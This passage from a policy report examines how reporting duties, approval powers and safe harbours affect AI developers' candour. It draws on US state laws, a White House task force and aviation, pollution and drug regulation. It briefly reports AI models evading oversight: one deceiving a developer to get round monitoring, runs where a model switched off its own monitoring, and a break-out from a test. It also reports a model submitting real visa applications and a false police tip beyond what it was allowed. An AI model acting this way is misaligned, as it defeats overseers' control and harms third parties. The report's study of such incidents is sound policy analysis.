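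New York enacted a similar law in late 2025 and Illinois in mid-2026, according to KPMG (2026). The Illinois law goes further by requiring an independent third-party audit, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The bill gave companies 72 hours to report a critical incident, or 24 if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*. None of the three laws requires developers to submit their models for state testing or get the state's permission to release them.

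#### What developers did before and after

California's SB 53 largely made an existing practice mandatory, because the leading companies already had safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first ones in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. MultiState reports that OpenAI later endorsed the approach the three states share as the basis for a national standard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate.

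Voluntary cooperation grew during the first year of SB 53. Three more developers signed agreements with the US institute, and developers kept sending models to the British one. This growth can't be credited to the law, because alarm over Mythos and pressure from the White House are much better explanations. But a state reporting duty did not stop these companies from working with federal and foreign testers.

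There is less evidence on compliance with the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI's risks. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. A year after the law passed, the report still listed ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents as one of California's tasks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a judgement about the laws' design and would hold even if the companies' reports turned out to be poor.

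Outsiders cannot yet count the incident reports that companies file under SB 53, because the act exempts the reports from California's public records law. The exemption should make companies more willing to write them frankly. The state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027, and it will cover only the incidents that companies reported.

#### Incidents that the law does not cover

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face hack, which injured nobody, probably fell outside the definition. The three unexplained runs in the earlier example, in which a model switched off its own monitoring, might also fall outside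 it, because nobody could yet show that they made a catastrophe more likely.

Although a reporting law applied to developers, they could therefore choose whether to disclose many of the most discussed incidents of 2026. In late November, companies were still deciding "how, when, and what to report" when a model broke out, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

A broader definition would cover more, but engineers would also have to report things they did not understand. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) instead criticises the law for requiring too little, concluding that it "merely provides disclosure of intentions" when companies should have to demonstrate that their safeguards work.

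### The White House demand of October 2026

#### Anthropic's disclosure and the response

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic contacted the State Department about 20 visa applications that one of its models had submitted during a test. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on the department's website and submitted that instead, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of the applications. A model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

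The next day Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, issued a statement, which *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed in full. The task force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, that the process was "not optional", and that it would not tolerate delay. Its leaders also told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and to help anyone the incidents had harmed.

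The statement specified no penalties and cited no statute. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the developers, apparently the September accord that Trump had called "morally binding". Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the administration created the task force to implement that accord and might let the industry set up its own standards body. The demand thus falls somewhere between a request and a duty to report. A company that ignored it would risk angering officials who had other ways to hurt it, but it is hard to say which law the company would have broken.

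#### Why Anthropic came forward

Anthropic made its disclosure before the demand, so the demand cannot have caused it. But Anthropic was under other pressure. Bot Mutiny notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Anthropic also filed to go public later in October, which gives a company strong legal reasons not to hide problems from investors.

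In the disclosure model's terms, the incidents also had a high chance of detection. The State Department had the visa applications and the police had the false tip, so either could have traced them. Anthropic's openness about the incidents is therefore weaker evidence of candour than a report of something only its own engineers knew would be.

The Philadelphia case also shows the limits of a reporting deadline. The model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. According to Hoefer, the police complained of a delay of about two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Even a strict deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened the delay by only a week or two, much less than better monitoring would have.

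#### The price of disclosure

The White House publicly rebuked Anthropic within a week of the company coming forward, describing its models' actions as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny, citing Axios. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chaired the task force that was asking companies for immediate disclosure. The FTC had opened its investigation earlier, so the demands were probably not a response to Anthropic's report. Even so, a lawyer at another developer would notice that a frank report might reach the head of an agency investigating her client.

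Hoefer explains why the most useful reports also carry the most legal risk for the company that writes them. A good report covers what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Another developer could use that information to prevent a similar failure, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it to establish "what a company knew and when".

Officials still moved quickly to build a reporting system. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, at its first formal meeting on 15 October. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. The next day NIST and two security agencies published guidance on what they call control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that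 nobody told it to take and that undermine its operator's controls. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The three unexplained runs might qualify, which makes this definition much wider than California's.

The guidance is voluntary and also covers near misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents. Within one week, the administration had declared reporting compulsory in a statement that included no penalties, then asked for the most detailed information on a voluntary basis.

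#### The relief from liability

The task force met again on 12 November, this time discussing how to make reporting legally safer. Accounts differ on who would benefit. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report, says providers of critical infrastructure would be able to describe attacks "without fear of legal consequences". EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which also draws on Reuters, gives banking, energy and emergency services as examples. These are mostly targets of attacks rather than companies that build the models.

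Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, gives a different account. It says the task force urged agencies to limit the liability of AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, for at least 12 months. It also says officials warned that existing standards for regulatory action might have "a chilling effect on information sharing". The post gives the wrong date for the meeting, and Reuters is the more reliable source on who would benefit.

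A memo that followed in December gave agencies 12 months to encourage companies to report cyber threats voluntarily, and it eased the companies' liability, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026). This is a form of safe harbour, but a safe harbour for cyber threats may not cover a developer whose own model caused the problem.

On either account, the officials evidently believed that fear of legal consequences makes companies disclose less. If they had expected stern words to produce full reports, they would have had little reason to offer protection a month later. Opponents of approval powers describe the same mechanism, and these officials accepted it while running a compulsory disclosure programme. But this is evidence only of what the officials believed, and they may have been reacting to complaints from companies rather than to a measured fall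 in reporting.

The timing has another explanation. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a 2015 law protecting companies when they share information about cyberattacks was due to expire in December. Officials would have needed a replacement even if no AI model had ever misbehaved.

Relief for victims could also affect developers indirectly. If an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a bank, a bank protected from penalties for its own weak security might report the attack promptly and in detail. The developer would then be more likely to be caught if it said nothing, so it would have more reason to report the escape first. The same protection would not encourage developers to report flaws that never affect anyone outside the company, which are the ones an AI institute most needs to hear about early.

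### Powers that developers have yet to face

The duties that exist are concentrated on the lower rungs of the ladder, and governments have barely used the stronger ones.

| Power | Where it applies in the EU and the United States | Known use against frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | EU; state laws; federal duty in 2024 | EU requests for information since August 2026 |
| Compelled access | EU, mainly for models already on the market | No published EU evaluation |
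| Binding approval | No statute | None, apart from informal American requests |
| Halt power | EU; American export controls | Two Anthropic models in June 2026 |

The weaker laws also impose the duties that companies objected to least. California's 2024 bill, which was vetoed, would have banned the deployment of some models, required audits and created a dedicated regulatory board. Stanford Law School observes that those provisions were politically unacceptable in the state, while transparency and incident reporting were acceptable. Companies have cooperated under the duties that passed, but their calm response to SB 53 is a poor guide to how they would treat a regulator that could block a launch.

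The record contains no case of approval by an AI institute. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) argue in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the Trump administration already requires approval in effect, and the request to limit GPT-5.6 supports their claim. But there is no published procedure for that approval, so a company can't easily learn whether candour speeds it up or slows it down. A statute could improve or worsen the effect of candour.

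Three bills before Congress in early December would give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations for testing, which would keep the testers somewhat separate from the regulator.

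The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to the arrangement in dispute, in which engineers work beside officials whose findings could stop a launch. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally, and the commerce secretary could block a release judged unacceptably dangerous. The US institute could also limit how fast a company's models improve. Cooperation under the act could then be compared with cooperation in the present voluntary tests. But Hashim and colleagues note that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, the comparison could not begin before the second half of 2028.

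## What aviation, medicines and pollution control show about compulsion and candour

Other industries have dealt for decades with public bodies that can fine a company, ground its aircraft or refuse to let it sell a drug. Their experience is the best available evidence of how such powers affect candour, although no industry closely resembles frontier AI. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they release new ones every few weeks. Much of what they might conceal would be hard to detect, and testers often need help from the company's engineers to understand a model. Industries that share more of these conditions offer better evidence about AI.

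### Why American pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The approach chart was ambiguous. According to NASA's history of the case, a United Airlines crew had already reported the problem to their company, and other United pilots had heard about it. So had the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and punishes them for breaking its rules. But the industry had no accepted way to get such a warning to every airline quickly.

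In spring 1975 the FAA launched a confidential reporting programme and promised not to punish people who used it, but few pilots trusted the promise. According to *NASA's ASRS*, an article in the trade magazine Aero Crew News, reporting to the FAA "was seen as confessing a crime to the police". The FAA soon recognised that its enforcement role would discourage pilots from using a system it ran.

The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive the reports. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes NASA as an "independent research organization without regulatory or enforcement authority", which also fairly describes the UK institute. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened the following April.

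#### What the immunity covers

Under the current rules, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin attendant fills in a form describing what happened, which includes a strip with their name. NASA date-stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and normally keeps no copy. Its staff remove anything else that could identify the people involved, then pass on urgent hazards to the FAA.

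The FAA may not use these reports, or anything derived from them, to punish anyone. It can still act on a violation it discovers in another way, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent, they had no violation in the previous five years, and they can prove they sent NASA a report within ten days. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents, and NASA forwards reports of those to the authorities with the names attached.

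AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that the promise of strong immunity came only after a "significant bureaucratic battle". It adds that legislation later named NASA as the recipient of reports so that nobody could quietly move the job to another body.

NASA received 1,464 reports in the first three months of the Aviation Safety Reporting System and sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards, according to a NASA summary. By 1997 it was receiving about 32,000 reports a year, mostly from pilots, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997).

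These figures show that people used the system, but not how much NASA's involvement contributed. The FAA's own programme ran only briefly, air traffic grew, and pilots learned over time that the promise was kept. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, cite a 2004 finding by congressional auditors that neither agency had a formal way to measure the programme's overall effectiveness.

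#### How far the case carries over to AI

The ASRS is the best evidence for separating testers from enforcers. The same pilots, facing the same rules, were reluctant to tell the FAA about their mistakes but willing to tell NASA. Their reluctance also supports the fear that enforcement powers reduce candour, since they held back even after the FAA had promised leniency.

But the system also depends on the FAA's powers. Suppose a pilot strays from her assigned altitude and doesn't know whether a controller noticed. If she reports it to NASA, she is protected from suspension if the FAA finds out. If the FAA could not suspend her, she would lose this reason to report. Likewise, an AI institute could offer developers a safe harbour only in a country where some public body had the power to penalise them.

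Anonymity would be much harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Tens of thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so a report about a confusing chart could come from any of them, but a report about a frontier model's unusual training method might identify the company even with the name removed. If NASA-style editing removed every identifying detail, testers would no longer know which model to examine.

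NASA also needs less continuing help from the people who report to it. According to NASA, its analysts include active and retired pilots, as well as retired controllers and mechanics. They can therefore understand most reports without the airline's help. But an AI tester who hears that a model switched off its own monitoring may need weeks of help from the engineers who trained it.

The rules also protect individuals who make mistakes, whereas a developer deciding whether to disclose a flaw is a company with a launch at stake. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) describes a separate scheme for companies. Airlines and manufacturers use it to report their apparent violations directly to the FAA, so companies will sometimes report themselves to a regulator that can punish them. The ASRS could be a closer model for individual AI engineers, who might tell a neutral body about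 concerns their employer's lawyers would rather keep internal.

### When factories report their own violations

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Audit Policy has reduced fines for companies that report their own violations of environmental rules. A company must report within 21 days of finding the violation and before an inspector announces a visit, and it normally has 60 days to fix the problem. The EPA then waives the punitive part of the fine, or three quarters of that part if the company found the violation without a systematic audit. The company still pays back whatever it saved by breaking the rule. Violations that caused serious harm do not qualify.

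Researchers have tested whether enforcement makes companies more or less likely to report their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) combined disclosure and enforcement records and found that a facility was more likely to report itself if the EPA had recently inspected it, prosecuted it or singled it out for closer scrutiny. Toffel and Short later concluded from this and similar studies that a company is most likely to report a violation when it expects the regulator to find it anyway.

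#### The size of the effect

*Should You Turn Yourself In* (Stafford, 2007) quantifies a similar pattern among about 631,000 American sites that handled hazardous waste, 325 of which disclosed a violation in 2001. Stafford jointly estimated what led sites to disclose and what led inspectors to visit them in 2002, because a site that expects an inspection has more reason to disclose.

A typical site had about a 2 in 10,000 chance of disclosing a violation that year. The chance roughly doubled if inspectors had visited at least once in the previous five years. An inspection in 2001 alone had no clear effect, so a history of visits seems to matter more than one recent visit. Laws that gave companies immunity from state fines also roughly doubled the chance of disclosure, but laws that only kept audit documents out of court had no clear effect. Together, the threat of discovery and the promise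 of leniency seem to have encouraged companies to disclose violations.

Disclosure lowered a site's chance of inspection as well as its fine. For the typical site, the chance of an inspection the next year fell from 1.87% to 0.04% after a disclosure. Across all sites, the average reduction was about four fifths.

Inspectors may visit sites where they expect more violations, and those sites would also have more to disclose. Stafford could not observe violations that nobody reported or found, so the choice of sites may explain some of the apparent effect of inspections.

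By contrast, *Corporate self policing and the environment* found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure. It compared 551 companies that used the Audit Policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that regulators had caught. That comparison may have hidden an effect, because regulators catch many companies by inspecting them. But Pfarrer et al. found, among more than 2,500 public companies, that formal sanctions made firms less likely to correct misleading accounts voluntarily, while informal pressure from others in their industry made them more likely to. Correcting accounts may lead investors to sue, however, so confessing could be much riskier than under the Audit Policy.

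#### Companies mostly confess to small things

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared the violations that companies disclosed with those the EPA found itself. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but only 17% of those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The average fine for a disclosed violation, before any reduction, was $5,674, compared with $17,800 in the EPA's administrative cases and $527,236 in the cases it took to court. In one EPA newsletter, 511 of 600 disclosed violations were a single telephone company's failures to tell local authorities about batteries containing acid.

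Pfaff and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on the part of the fine that the EPA does not waive. Let *F* be the whole fine, *x* the share that the EPA waives if the company confesses, and *q* the chance of being caught otherwise. A company that confesses pays *F(1 − x)*, and one that stays silent expects to pay *qF*. Confession is cheaper when

*x > 1 − q*.

If a company has a 10% chance of being caught, confessing saves it money only if the EPA waives more than 90% of the fine. The EPA waives only the punitive part. For a missing form, that is nearly all of the fine, so the company confesses. A factory that saved millions by not installing a filter would still have to pay back that saving, so it stays silent unless it is very likely to be caught. Doubling both parts of the fine would not change either decision, because the EPA would still waive the same share.

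A developer that needs approval faces a similar problem, because a safe harbour can remove the fine for reporting a fault but not the delay. The delay usually hurts the developer more than the fine, so under a safe harbour developers would tend to report minor faults but not serious ones.

Minor disclosures can also mislead the regulator. Stafford warns that a company could disclose something trivial to gain an "enforcement holiday" and then commit worse violations. An AI developer might similarly report many harmless jailbreaks and earn a reputation for openness that makes testers less suspicious of its next model.

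It is unclear how often this happens. The 2008 version of Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that facilities with clean records had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution after they committed to monitoring themselves, but found no such improvement at facilities with poor records. Regulators relaxed their scrutiny of only the clean facilities. In Stafford's data on hazardous waste, by contrast, inspections fell more at sites with poor records. The version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* published in 2011 is more positive, reporting that disclosers in general improved and had earned the lighter treatment.

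Smaller penalties for companies that report their own misconduct can also increase harm. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) show in a theoretical model that this can happen when deterrence is weak and misconduct is profitable, because the reduced penalties can make misconduct more profitable still. A government could create this problem if it offered AI developers a generous safe harbour but could not detect concealment.

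#### What inspectors could do with a handful of companies

The results of the pollution studies are mixed, but they mostly support the case for enforcement powers, since companies under closer scrutiny tended to disclose more. However, the EPA could not stop a factory from launching its next product, so the studies apply to a duty to report backed by inspections and fines, and provide little evidence about binding approval.

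Inspection is easier in frontier AI because there are few developers. Inspectors visited only 3% of US hazardous waste sites in 2001, and almost 90% had gone uninspected for five years. An AI regulator could examine every major model from every leading developer, though it would have to work much faster than the US Environmental Protection Agency.

An AI regulator would find it harder to know what to look for than a pollution regulator does. An inspector can check whether a factory has filed a form required by a written rule, but the engineer in the earlier example, who noticed three odd runs out of 5,000, might have broken no rule. If disclosures about pollution were mostly minor even when the violations were well defined, a general duty to report AI incidents would probably not lead developers to disclose many early doubts.

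Later figures suggest the pattern lasted. The National Law Review reports that more than 10,000 organisations had disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities since 1995, and that about 55% of the violations were of one law, which requires companies to tell the authorities about hazardous chemicals.

### Why drug companies seek out the body that can refuse them

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has found it safe and effective. This is the power that opponents of binding approval fear most. The company must also notify the agency and wait 30 days before testing the drug on people. If an approval power made companies avoid early contact, drug makers would be expected to avoid the FDA until their applications were finished.

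Drug companies make thousands of requests each year for formal meetings with the FDA, even though it can reject their drugs. Many ask for one meeting before the first human trial, another before the large trials on which approval will depend, and a third before they apply for approval. They send the FDA their data and questions in advance, including ambiguous or disappointing results.

Companies seek many of these meetings because the FDA has the power to approve or reject their drugs. Large trials can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and the FDA may require a company to repeat one if it measures the wrong outcome or recruits too few patients. Only the FDA can say with authority what evidence will satisfy it. Federal regulations also reward companies for asking early. If a company and the FDA agree on a trial's design at the meeting before the large trials, the FDA will normally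 presume that the design is good enough for approval, unless the science changes significantly.

The FDA's experience shows that a power of approval can raise the value of the institute's help, which the earlier disclosure model treated as fixed. In the invented example, the help was worth $5 million and disclosing a finding to an approving body had an expected cost of $20 million, so the developer stayed silent unless it feared a penalty. Suppose early advice also cut the chance of a final refusal from 30% to 10%. If a refusal caused a delay costing $100 million, that advice would be worth another $20 million. The help would then be worth $25 million, and the developer would disclose the finding even if nobody could catch it hiding one.

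The power to refuse approval encourages companies to consult the FDA early only when its advice makes later refusal less likely. A company gains a lot by asking which of two ways to test a drug, but much less by disclosing something alarming that it doubts the FDA would find. Frequent meetings are therefore good evidence that approval powers need not end early contact, but weaker evidence that companies volunteer bad news.

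The law requires drug companies to report the most important bad news from their trials. They must tell the FDA within 15 days about a serious and unexpected side effect that the drug may have caused, or within seven days if it was fatal or life-threatening. Doctors and patients outside the company have usually seen the harm too, so hiding it is risky for the company.

Even so, companies sometimes withhold safety information. In September 2006 an FDA advisory committee reviewed the safety of Trasylol, a Bayer drug that reduced bleeding during heart surgery. Bayer did not tell the committee about a study it had commissioned, whose preliminary findings linked the drug to deaths and serious kidney damage. The FDA learned of the study days later. Bayer called the omission a mistake. The FDA's power to remove the drug from the market had not ensured that the committee saw the study.

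#### Sixty days for a meeting

Like AI testers, the FDA depends heavily on companies for evidence, because it does not run the trials itself. But it can more easily notice missing data, because it sees the plan for a trial before the company has any results, and its inspectors can check records at the hospitals involved. An AI institute rarely sees the plan for training a model and may never learn which tests the developer ran.

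The larger difference between drugs and AI is speed. Developing a drug commonly takes about ten years, and the FDA aims to hold many of its planning meetings within 60 days of a request. In early 2026, a leading AI developer replaced its model about every 49 days, so a model might already have a successor by the time such a meeting took place. A body approving AI models would have to answer within days and state its standards clearly enough for developers to plan around them. The FDA has had decades to work out what counts as evidence that a drug is safe, but the science of testing AI is much less settled, and developers would find advice less useful if the standards behind it kept changing.

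### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

The Boeing 737 MAX is the strongest warning from an industry where regulatory approval is mandatory. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017. One operated by Lion Air crashed in October 2018 and one operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

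Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to much lower speeds, including just after take-off. An FAA group had to decide how much training pilots would need before moving from the older 737. In its 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group about the change. The group removed MCAS from its final report on training, so airlines' manuals and courses left it out too.

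Boeing had a large financial interest in the training decision. It had promised airlines that pilots could learn to fly the new model without simulator training. It had also agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training, according to the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft.

The timing of the decision may also have mattered. The FAA group had provisionally accepted the lighter training in August 2016, and Boeing's chief technical pilot discovered the extended version of MCAS that November. Telling a regulator about a problem before it decides can help a company get the answer right, but once the company has a favourable decision, new information can only put that decision at risk. An AI developer might likewise talk openly about a model with an approving body before the standards were settled, then keep quiet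 about a flaw it found in the last week before launch.

#### Whether the approval power was to blame

The case supports the fear that needing approval gives a company reasons to hide bad news, but several facts complicate that reading. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him too. In 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that FAA flight test staff had known about the change to MCAS, while key certification engineers and the staff responsible for training had not. The FAA therefore already had some of the missing information, as it had the warning about the Dulles approach in 1974.

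Boeing probably would not have told a purely advisory body more, either. The discount to Southwest depended on a training requirement, so Boeing would have had less to hide if the FAA had no power to impose one. But the same commercial pressure could have led it to fly the aircraft with the same software and no outside review. The need for FAA approval gave Boeing a motive to conceal the change but also gave the FAA a chance to catch it. Once the risk was clear, the FAA used its power to ground the aircraft in the United States for 20 months.

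Congress responded in December 2020 by strengthening the approval process. It required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's command, and tightened supervision of the company employees who do certification work for the agency.

#### Regulators who depend on the company's engineers

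The 737 MAX case is closer to frontier AI than either drugs or pollution in two respects. Boeing and Airbus dominate the market for large airliners, so the FAA could not easily treat Boeing as one applicant among many. The FAA also lacked the staff to check everything and had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf.

These employees were meant to act for the FAA while working for Boeing. The House committee cited an internal survey in which 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also reported that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the slower response.

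That test result existed in writing, so a law could have required Boeing to produce it and punished the company for withholding it. But the FAA didn't know to ask for it. An AI institute with an approval power could easily be in the same position, especially if it relied on the developer's staff to choose which tests to show it. Placing officials inside the companies, as the draft SAFE AI Act proposes, might help if those officials worked for the government alone.

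Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines and victims' families, and $243.6 million of it a criminal fine. By then the crashes had made discovery almost certain. The prospect of paying could have influenced the earlier decision only if somebody at Boeing had expected the aircraft to crash and investigators to trace the cause.

### How a fine can replace goodwill

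The discussion of the earlier cases mostly assumes that companies and pilots weigh the consequences for themselves. People sometimes also cooperate because they feel it is the decent thing to do, and a penalty might weaken that feeling. The best-known evidence comes from a day-care experiment in Haifa, Israel, which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000 as *A Fine Is a Price*.

The two economists followed ten private day-care centres for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when they were late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

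Lateness rose at the centres with fines and settled within a few weeks at roughly twice its previous level. There was no such rise at the four centres without fines. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, but parents kept arriving late as often as they had under it.

Gneezy and Rustichini considered two explanations. Before the fine, parents might have felt that being late took advantage of the teacher's kindness. After it, they could pay and feel that they owed nothing more. Parents might also have vaguely feared that the centre could expel their child, then learned from the fine that the worst outcome was paying 10 shekels.

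Both explanations could apply to AI. A developer that is late in giving testers a model may now worry about embarrassment, a minister's anger or harsher legislation. If the law set a modest fine, the developer could compare that known sum with the profit from launching on time. A company that paid a fine, such as the minimum in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, might also feel that it owed the testers no further help.

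The experiment is stronger evidence against small penalties than against penalties in general. A fine of 1,000 shekels would presumably have got most parents to the centre on time. In a separate experiment on payment for effort, also published in 2000, Gneezy and Rustichini found that people performed worse for small payments than for none, while larger payments improved performance. The EU's maximum fine for AI developers is large enough that they would be unlikely to treat it as a fee.

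But a larger fine helps only if officials can see the behaviour they are punishing. Everyone at a day-care centre can see when a parent is late, and testers would notice if a developer withheld a model, but they would rarely notice if an engineer didn't mention a hunch. If a penalty made engineers feel that they had done their duty once the company had filed its report, raising the fine would not get them to share their doubts again.

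Parents in the experiment, dealing with a teacher they see every day, are also a poor match for a developer dealing with a government. Earlier evidence suggests that developers cooperate mainly for expert help, reputation and good standing with officials, which a fine would not remove. Goodwill matters more to individual engineers, who may call a tester because they like working with her or worry about what their model could do. The experiment is therefore most relevant to informal cooperation, and even there it gives reason for concern but does not show how much cooperation would be lost.

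The parents' behaviour after the fine ended is the more troubling result for legislators who hope to try enforcement and reverse it if it fails, because repealing a law might not restore the earlier relationship. American AI developers kept working with the US institute after President Trump revoked the federal reporting duty in January 2025, which offers some reassurance. But that duty was light and had never involved the institute in punishing anyone.
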